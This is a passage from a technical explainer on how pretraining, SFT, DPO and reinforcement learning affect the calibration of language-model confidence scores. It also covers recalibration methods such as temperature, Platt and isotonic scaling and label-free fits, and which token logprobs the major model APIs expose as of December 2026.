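Here z is a reply to question x, g* is the largest group, c is its share, and τ(c) sets the size of the adjustment. With τ(0.7) = −0.44, the group's share falls from 0.70 to 0.60, while the relative probabilities of the wordings inside it stay the same. This lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, as in the two-city example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this form would lower its loss.

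The rest of the argument is less complete. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, then ask when these adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make all Canberra replies less likely, it has to change the probabilities of openings such as "It's" and "The" before it has named a city. To do that, it must estimate from the question alone how likely its reply is to name Canberra. It doesn't need to know whether Canberra is right, so researchers can test for this ability without an answer key.

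The theory makes three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training that doesn't use cross-entropy can break this calibration, although the theory doesn't imply that it must. Written reasoning can break it too, because a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

### Tests of the three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions. The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA, the harder factual set SimpleQA, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which mostly contains competition-level math. Each prompt had five worked examples and called for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 replies per question and ran more than 650 evaluations in total.

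Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models gave better calibrated probabilities to option letters, so confidence in option letters seems to behave differently from confidence in direct answers.

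Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The most informative comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). SFT trains on example replies with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, while DPO trains on pairs of replies where one is marked as better. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

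Reasoning hurt calibration on math, making base models underconfident. If 25 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the semantic confidence is only 0.5 even though the most common answer is right. This happened repeatedly with base models. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The underconfidence is compatible with answer-token scores near 1 after written reasoning, because those scores leave out the disagreement between different lines of reasoning.

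Nakkiran and colleagues tested the self-prediction condition directly by training small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models with the largest prediction errors also had the worst calibration. Most of these cases involved reasoning, so the result partly repeats the third prediction. In the one exception, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in full sentences without reasoning and was still both hard to predict and poorly calibrated, as the theory predicts.

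The theory may also explain why the image classifiers that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues studied in 2017 were overconfident despite being trained with cross-entropy. Developers of classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even if the loss on new data gets worse, while developers of language models usually stop before that loss starts to rise.

All this assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that base models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, because its questions are based on common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the options, so misleading questions don't always make a model miscalibrated.

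### How rewards concentrate probability

Now suppose the model with two candidate cities gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it names the larger city with probability q, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest at q = 1. Increasing q from 0.6 to 1 raises accuracy from 52% to 60%, so the training works as intended. But the model now names Sydney as Australia's capital with complete confidence, and across these countries its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.4 on average.

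Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, limit how far a single update can move the model, but that repeated updates keep adding probability to any answer with even a slight advantage. Benchmark scoring adds to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model trained toward such scores gains by guessing.

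DPO gets to a similar place by another route. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. Suppose raters prefer one of two replies 60% of the time, the starting model gives both the same probability, and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the sigmoid equals 0.6, which requires the preferred reply to be about 58 times as likely as the other. If these are the only two replies, the preferred one gets a probability of 0.98. DPO thus estimates the preference correctly but makes the preferred reply's own probability far too high. If raters always choose the same reply, the loss keeps falling however large the ratio grows.

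An experiment in *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this account. In Mistral-7B trained for several passes over the data, capping the growth of this ratio reduced the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO.

### Measurements before and after post-training

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison, a pair of plots. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007, and the post-trained model had 0.074. The plots include the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. Many wrong options correctly get a probability near 0, which lowers the average error, so these figures aren't directly comparable with an ECE computed only on chosen answers.

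Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same pattern a year earlier. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, although a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

Recent open models are still overconfident after post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ECE of 0.237 for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct across the 57 subjects of MMLU. The paper treats base models as well enough calibrated to guide the correction of their post-trained versions. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs for the post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B (0.108), Qwen2.5-14B (0.167) and Gemma-3-27B (0.238). The differences between families are large, so knowing only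 that a model was post-trained gives little indication of how overconfident it will be.

Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 on 22,267 trivia questions:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
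| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Removing the chat format eliminates about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so the counts don't support the paper's conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. The weights still matter, because even with a plain prompt the post-trained models made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models. The paper's tables disagree on some counts for the same models, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

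### Which kinds of post-training do the most damage

Huang and colleagues also followed Llama-3.1-8B through the published stages of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the changes. The last column is calculated from their figures.

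| Stage | Right, confidence ≥ 0.95 | Wrong, confidence ≥ 0.95 | Error rate at ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

If the scores were calibrated, at most 5% of the answers at this confidence level would be wrong. The base model meets that standard, and each later training stage takes the model further from it. Confident errors become almost 14 times as common, but confident correct answers also nearly quadruple, so the error rate among confident answers only triples.

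SFT made calibration somewhat worse here even though it uses cross-entropy. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like the training data, because a broad collection of chat examples may not resemble obscure trivia.

SFT on the right data can repair calibration. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. They measured confidence by the probability of the label for classification answers, and by a yes-or-no version of P(True) for other answers.

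| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how further training affects an overconfident model, not how much each method harms a base model's calibration. The training data also included questions about whether answers were correct, so SFT trained the confidence score directly on graded examples.

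*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar split. SFT reduced ECE to about 0.07 on CSQA's commonsense questions, while GRPO was 3% more accurate on average but left the models extremely overconfident. Unlike the SFT models, the GRPO models reasoned before answering, so the reward may not be the only cause.

Preference and reward training therefore look more harmful to calibration than SFT, but it isn't clear from the evidence whether DPO or reinforcement learning is worse. In the Tülu models, DPO increased the number of confident errors more than RLVR did, but RLVR started from a model already trained with DPO.

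### Whether the ranking survives

If post-training only sharpened every distribution, as a lower temperature does, right answers would still mostly score above wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature result suggests that this roughly happened to their models. They warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

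Post-trained models' confidence scores often still rank correct answers above wrong ones. The five post-trained models that Xie and colleagues tested without further training had average AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.810, despite ECEs of up to 0.256. But sharpened scores are harder to use. When Xie and colleagues raised the threshold for looking up more information from 0.10 to 0.90, the share of TriviaQA questions on which Qwen3-4B's confidence fell below it rose only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because few scores lay in between. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

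Scores can also become so extreme that they tie. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Adjusting the scores afterward cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when their scores are identical.

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy lost nearly all its ability to rank answers after post-training, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.51. These figures come from an analysis of high-confidence errors, 68.4% of which recurred when they sampled the model again, so they may not apply to ordinary answers. The loss isn't universal, since Zollo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.836 for agreement among samples from reasoning models.

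Post-training also changes some answers, not just the confidence in them. Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the option probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, layer by layer. Where both versions chose the same option, the layers barely differed and post-training only raised the final confidence. Where they chose different options, the probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer. Some divergence is inevitable when the answers differ, but these cases show that post-training doesn't act like a single temperature change applied to every question.

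The worst result for ranking comes from *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on math problems and measured its confidence before it began to reason. Averaged over four math tests, AUROC was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after SFT and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. The last figure is well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it then got wrong. Reversing the score would give 0.680, but you would need graded answers to know to do this.

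## Correcting miscalibrated scores with labelled or unlabelled data

Recalibration fits a function that turns raw scores into better calibrated ones without changing the model. The usual methods need graded answers, which can't be the ones used to train a correctness head. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that a classifier does better on its training data than on new data, so a function fitted to the training data would leave the scores too close to 0 and 1.

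### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax. To fit T, you run the model on N questions with known answers, record the logit of every option, and search for the T with the lowest cross-entropy loss:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \frac{\exp(z_{i,y_i}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_{i,k}/T)}$$

Here z_{i,k} is the logit of option k on question i, and y_i is the right option.

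Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and the options' logits are always 4, 2, 1 and 0, as in the Canberra question. In this invented example, the option with logit 4 is right 51 times, the one with logit 2 is right 23 times, and those with logits 1 and 0 are right 16 and 10 times.

| T | Probability of the top option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.525 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.216 |
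| 2.5 | 0.51 | 1.205 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.210 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.230 |

The loss is lowest at a temperature near 2.5, where the top option's probability matches its accuracy of 51%. Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, so Canberra is still the model's choice and accuracy never changes.

Guo and colleagues named the method temperature scaling in 2017 and found that its single parameter worked well on most of their image and document datasets. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their preference-trained models with a temperature of 2.5, but that value doesn't carry over to newer models. Ma and colleagues fitted temperatures between 1.67 and 4.48 to the answer tokens of five newer models on three sets of math problems.

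However large T is, temperature scaling cannot lower the top option's probability below 0.25 when there are four options, or below 0.5 when the options are "True" and "False". If a model rates nearly all its answers as true but only 35% are right, no temperature can calibrate its P(True).

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, adds a second parameter:

$$q = \sigma(a s + b)$$

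Here, s is an answer's raw score on an unbounded scale. If the score is a probability c, it must first be converted to log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). Fitting chooses a and b to minimize cross-entropy against correctness labels, as in training a correctness head with a single input. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* presents temperature scaling as a simpler version, with 1/T as the only parameter.

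The constant b can move every score up or down. For Llama-3.1-8B's P(True), Ma and colleagues fitted a = 0.53 and b = 0.48 on GSM8K, but a = 0.57 and b = −1.74 on GSMHard. If s is the log-odds of "True", a raw score of 0.83 becomes 0.79 on GSM8K and 0.30 on GSMHard. Nearly all of that difference comes from b, which is lower on GSMHard because the model got only 35% of those problems right, compared with 82% on GSM8K.

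Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula for the curve. It minimizes the squared error on the graded answers, on the condition that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score:

$$\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - f(c_i))^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c_i) \ge f(c_j) \ \text{whenever} \ c_i \ge c_j$$

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) names the PAV algorithm (short for "pool adjacent violators") as a common way to fit it. The algorithm sorts the answers by raw score and starts with each answer's label as its corrected score. Wherever a corrected score is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the scores never fall. Here is an invented example with six answers:

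| Raw score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The labels at 0.70 and 0.83 are in the wrong order, so the algorithm averages them. Isotonic regression overfits small samples. In this example, every new answer with a raw score of 0.90 or more would get a corrected score of 1 based on three answers.

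### Effects on the ranking

An increasing function of a single score can't change the order of the answers, so Platt scaling with a positive slope a leaves AUROC unchanged, as does temperature scaling when there are only two options. But the fitted slope can be negative. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, Ma and colleagues fitted a = −0.30 to P(True), which reversed the ranking but still lowered ECE from 0.058 to 0.032.

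With more than two options, temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within each question but can change how the questions rank by the probability of their top option. Suppose another question has the logits 1.4, 0, −10 and −10. At T = 1, its top option has a probability of 0.80, just below Canberra's 0.83. At T = 2.5, its top option has 0.63 and Canberra has 0.51, because Canberra loses probability to three plausible rivals, while the other question's top option has only one.

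Isotonic regression creates ties, which can raise or lower AUROC. In the six-answer example, the wrong answer at 0.83 originally ranked above the right one at 0.70. They now tie, which raises AUROC from 0.875 to 0.94. On new answers, a tie may just as easily erase a correct order. scikit-learn recommends the Platt method for anyone who needs to keep the ranking.

### Results on math problems

These are the ECEs that Ma and colleagues report for the average probability of the answer tokens:

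| Model | Dataset | Fitted T | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.82 | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 2.37 | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.74 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSMHard | 2.27 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 1.68 | 0.304 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
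| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSMHard | 2.15 | 0.637 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 3.19 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSMHard | 3.62 | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 3.90 | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 4.48 | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

Both methods always helped with this score, and isotonic regression always helped more, including on SVAMP. But correcting an already well-calibrated score can make its calibration worse. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE of P(True) from 0.055 to 0.076.

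Some of the lowest ECEs come from scores that are nearly constant. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on SVAMP, Platt scaling cut the ECE of P(True) from 0.241 to 0.013. The fitted slope was only 0.022, so raw scores of 0.5 and 0.99 would become about 0.70 and 0.72. The corrected score mostly stays close to the model's accuracy of 73%. On GSMHard, Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token score has a Brier score of 0.219 after temperature scaling, only slightly better than the 0.228 from a constant equal to the model's accuracy.

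### How many graded answers it takes

Ma and colleagues had 7,473 graded problems for fitting on GSM8K and 919 on GSMHard, but found that 50 were enough for a large improvement. According to the scikit-learn documentation, isotonic regression should be expected to match or beat Platt scaling only with more than about 1,000. These figures are compatible because learning how accuracy varies with the score takes more data than estimating overall accuracy. When nearly every raw score is close to 1, knowing the model's overall accuracy is enough to correct most of the error, and 50 random answers estimate an accuracy of 35% to within about 5 percentage points on average.

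Harder datasets needed fewer examples. A random sample of 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B contains about 32 wrong ones on GSMHard but about 9 on GSM8K, and having fewer wrong answers makes the overconfidence harder to measure. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing samples with more wrong answers. Such a sample would make the model look less accurate than it is, so the fit would have to weight the answers to compensate.

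### Using a correction on other questions or models

Guo and colleagues assumed that the graded answers and the later ones come from the same distribution. Ma and colleagues tested corrections when the distributions differ, by fitting a correction on one dataset or model and applying it unchanged to another, the target. The table shows the ECE on the target, again for answer tokens.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
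|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

Applying the isotonic correction fitted on GSM8K to GSMHard lowered the ECE by 0.209, while applying the GSMHard correction to GSM8K raised it by 0.189. The difference in the model's accuracy on the two datasets explains most of this. The GSM8K correction lowers scores near 1 toward 0.82, which helps on GSMHard but is still far too high when only 35% of the answers are right. The GSMHard correction lowers them toward 0.35, which is much too low for GSM8K. The final errors are similarly large, at 0.413 on GSMHard and 0.355 on GSM8K. The changes have opposite signs mainly because the uncorrected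 score was much worse on GSMHard.

Using one model's temperature for another can also push scores close to 0. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE on GSM8K equals its accuracy of 0.824, as it would if every score were 0. The likely cause is that a temperature for free-form answers acts on the whole vocabulary. For example, suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 others have a billionth each. Raising the temperature to 2.5 would lower the right token's probability to about 0.04, because the unlikely tokens' small gains add up. Scores near 0 do less harm when most answers are wrong, which is why Qwen's temperature seems to help Llama on GSMHard.

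Ma and colleagues recommend fitting the correction on the same model and on questions of similar difficulty, which means checking it again whenever the model or the questions change.

### Correction without graded answers

Graded answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, while unlabeled questions are plentiful. In 2025, Luo and colleagues proposed using the base model as a substitute for the labels, since post-training is what makes most chat models overconfident. Both models answer the same multiple-choice questions, and the fit chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. To measure closeness it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

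$$L(T) = \sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_{\text{base}} = \hat y_{\text{post}}]\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{\mathrm{softmax}_k(z(x)/T)}$$

Here p_k is the base model's probability for option k, and z contains the post-trained model's logits. The term in square brackets leaves out every question where the two models choose different options.

Suppose the post-trained model has the usual logits for the Canberra question, and the base model gives Canberra 0.51, Sydney 0.23, Melbourne 0.16 and Perth 0.10 (all invented). The best temperature is again about 2.5. If the base model instead gives Sydney 0.60, Canberra 0.20, and Melbourne and Perth 0.10 each, the best temperature rises to about 6.5. This lowers Canberra's probability to 0.34, even though the post-trained model is right. If the base model preferred Melbourne strongly enough, the loss would keep falling as T increased, with all four probabilities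 approaching 0.25.

These disagreements bias the fit because the base model's confidence applies only to its own answer. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of the questions, and on those the post-trained model is right 60% of the time and the base model 25%. Even if the base model is perfectly calibrated, copying its confidence would leave the post-trained model's average confidence 0.07 below its accuracy (0.20 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.07).

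Luo and colleagues claim that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. The Sydney example contradicts this, because that probability is 0.20 but the best temperature is 6.5. The best temperature is infinite exactly when the average of the post-trained logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no greater than their unweighted average. The argument for leaving out disagreements doesn't depend on this correction.

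Averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU, the ECEs were:

| Model | Uncorrected | Label-free temperature | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The label-free method looks as good as fitting with labels here partly because the labeled fit had only each subject's small validation set. The base model can come from a different family than the model being calibrated. On medical exam questions, the method used Gemma-3-12B's base model to cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. For free-form answers, the method compares the two models' P(True) verdicts instead, which lowered Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.310 to 0.052.

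Luo and colleagues also report higher accuracy among the answers above any given confidence threshold. This is weaker evidence, because fewer answers pass the threshold when the scores are lowered. A fair comparison would keep the number of accepted answers the same.

### Learning from the disagreements

A 2026 successor by Luo and colleagues, called Dual-Align, also uses the questions on which the models disagree. It finds the layer where their option probabilities start to diverge most sharply. From there on, it measures how evenly the strength of each model's chosen option is spread over the remaining layers, and looks for a temperature that makes the two models match on this measure. The more sharply the models diverge on a question, the more this comparison counts relative to the comparison of final probabilities. The result is still a single temperature. These are the ECEs on MMLU:

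| Model | Uncorrected | 2025 method | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

In this test, correction with labels works clearly better than the 2025 method, and Dual-Align closes most of the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, matching only the final probabilities, without leaving out the disagreements, gave an ECE of 0.103, barely better than no correction. Finding the layer separately for each question may not be necessary, since always starting three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 0.028.

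Another approach takes the confidence directly from the base model. *BaseCal* (2026) either has the base model score the post-trained model's answer, or applies the base model's output layer to the post-trained model's hidden states through a trained projection. Zollo and colleagues tested base-model scoring on five Qwen3 reasoning models, with and without the written reasoning, and it did worse than self-consistency on every model and dataset. They didn't test a fitted temperature, but the result casts doubt on using a base model to judge a reasoning model's answers.

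### Retraining the model for calibration

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that no single temperature suits every domain, so they change the model instead. Their method, CALM, nests one optimization problem inside another (a bilevel optimization). The inner problem trains the model on labeled examples with a cross-entropy loss that rescales and shifts each token's logit. The outer problem adjusts those scales and shifts to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible, which needs no labels.

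They tested it on multiple-choice questions after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table shows ECE, except for the last column, which shows CALM's change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from another domain | Temperature from the same domain | CALM | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | −2.35 |
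| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | +0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | −0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | −8.20 |

A temperature fitted on another domain worsened calibration for two of the four models, while CALM improved it for all four. But a temperature from the right domain beat CALM every time and didn't reduce accuracy. Even when Jin and colleagues trained CALM on the same kind of questions as the test, its ECE was 0.175 for the Llama model and 0.253 for Mistral. CALM's objective reduces overconfidence by spreading out the predictions, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't be used to determine when the confidence is right. Jin and colleagues also chose the training settings by their ECE, which requires graded answers. CALM is therefore most useful when the later questions are unpredictable and some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

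### What each correction needs

| Correction | What it needs from the model | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, multiple choice | Logprobs of every option | Yes |
| Temperature scaling, free-form answers | Full logits at each answer token | Yes |
| Platt scaling | One score per answer | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | One score per answer | Yes |
| Label-free temperature (2025) | Logprobs of every option, from this model and a base model | No |
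| Dual-Align | Activations from the layers of both models, for the fit only | No |
| CALM | Weights that can be trained | Yes |

For multiple choice, logprobs work as well as logits because the two differ by the same constant for every option, and the softmax cancels it. Luo and colleagues could therefore correct GPT-4o without access to its logits. For free-form answers, a short list of the most likely tokens isn't enough, because a higher temperature also shifts probability to the tokens missing from the list.

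Platt scaling and isotonic regression work with any score, including a confidence that the model states in words. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so it must be capped, for example at 0.9999, before Platt scaling but not before isotonic regression.

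## What providers expose and what they withhold

Most people use the largest models through an API (application programming interface), which takes a prompt from their software and sends back a reply. The provider decides whether to return only text, include the logprob of each token the model chose, or also include the most likely alternatives at each position. The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't return hidden states.

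In general, the newer the commercial model, the less it returns. This is roughly how things stand in December 2026:

| Model | Logprob of the chosen token | Alternatives at each position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5, original version | No | No |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Yes, for ordinary text | Unreliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably not | Probably not |
| Claude models, OpenAI-compatible interface | No | No |
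| Gemini 2.5 | Reports conflict | Up to 20 where it works |
| Gemini 3 series | No | No |
| Gemini 4 series | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Open-weight models on a host's servers | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
| Open-weight models on your own hardware | Yes | The whole vocabulary |

### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), developers using GPT-4 could get the log probability (logprob) of every output token and of up to five alternatives per position. *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the limit on alternatives later rose to 20 and that logprobs can be missing when the model calls a function.

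Reasoning models are the main exception. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, writes that no reasoning model had returned logprobs since o1-preview. The original GPT-5 models reject requests for them with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

Later models return logprobs for some requests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested the API in early 2026 got chosen-token logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The requests they posted in full had reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but requesting two or more from the other three models caused a server error. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. The failures look more like a fault than a policy, since the API would normally reject a forbidden request explicitly.

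Structured output, a setting that forces the reply into a fixed format, removes the logprobs on some models. The thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that the same prompt to GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs without the setting and none with it. GPT-5.2 behaved the same way, while GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in both cases. This makes answer-token confidence harder to use, because a fixed format is the easiest way to find the answer in a reply.

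GPT-6 Astra probably returns no logprobs. According to LiteLLM, whose software routes requests to many providers, the model rejects the settings that would turn reasoning off or reduce it to a minimum. That makes logprobs unavailable if OpenAI still refuses them whenever a model reasons.

### Anthropic

Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API, but the replies don't include the log probabilities of tokens (logprobs). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples, lists the request for logprobs as "Ignored" and the logprobs in the reply as "Always empty", with no exception for any Claude model.

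The page doesn't cover the fields of Anthropic's own API. When that API has a replacement for an ignored setting, such as structured output, the page often points to it, but it points to none for logprobs. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic's own API doesn't offer logprobs either.

### Google

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini and withdrew them within about a year. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced the feature in July 2025 for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, with up to 20 alternatives per position, and told developers that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still had a section on logprobs in December 2025, but Google Cloud had removed the section by July 2026. The Japanese edition still lacked it in September.

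In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting no logprobs from either model, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said this was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Reports conflict on the 2.5 series, where a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported losing logprobs too.

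That reply doesn't settle the question for the Gemini 4 models. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first of the three in *Gemini 4 Argon* in October, and Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen to developers in November. They probably return no logprobs, since the documentation is missing, but the only sure test is to send a request.

Access was unreliable even before that. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of an earlier Gemini model hit a daily limit on logprob requests after three calls.

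### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit and hidden state. Someone who rents the same model from a hosting company may lose most of this access. In early 2025, Anyscale's *Output log probabilities* offered log probabilities for the chosen token and up to five alternatives, but not for two of the Llama 2 chat models. OGX, an open-source layer that gives different hosts a common API, supports log probabilities for the chosen token and lists support for alternatives as in progress.

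### Requests that fail silently

Some APIs accept a request for logprobs and then leave them out. Anthropic's compatibility layer silently ignores most fields it doesn't support. In the tests of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, requests for alternative tokens that didn't also ask for the chosen token's logprob returned a normal reply with no logprobs.

A program that replaces missing logprobs with 0 will record complete confidence in every answer that lacks them, because a logprob of 0 means a probability of 1. The program should instead treat an empty field as a missing score and raise an alert.

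### What a partial list still shows

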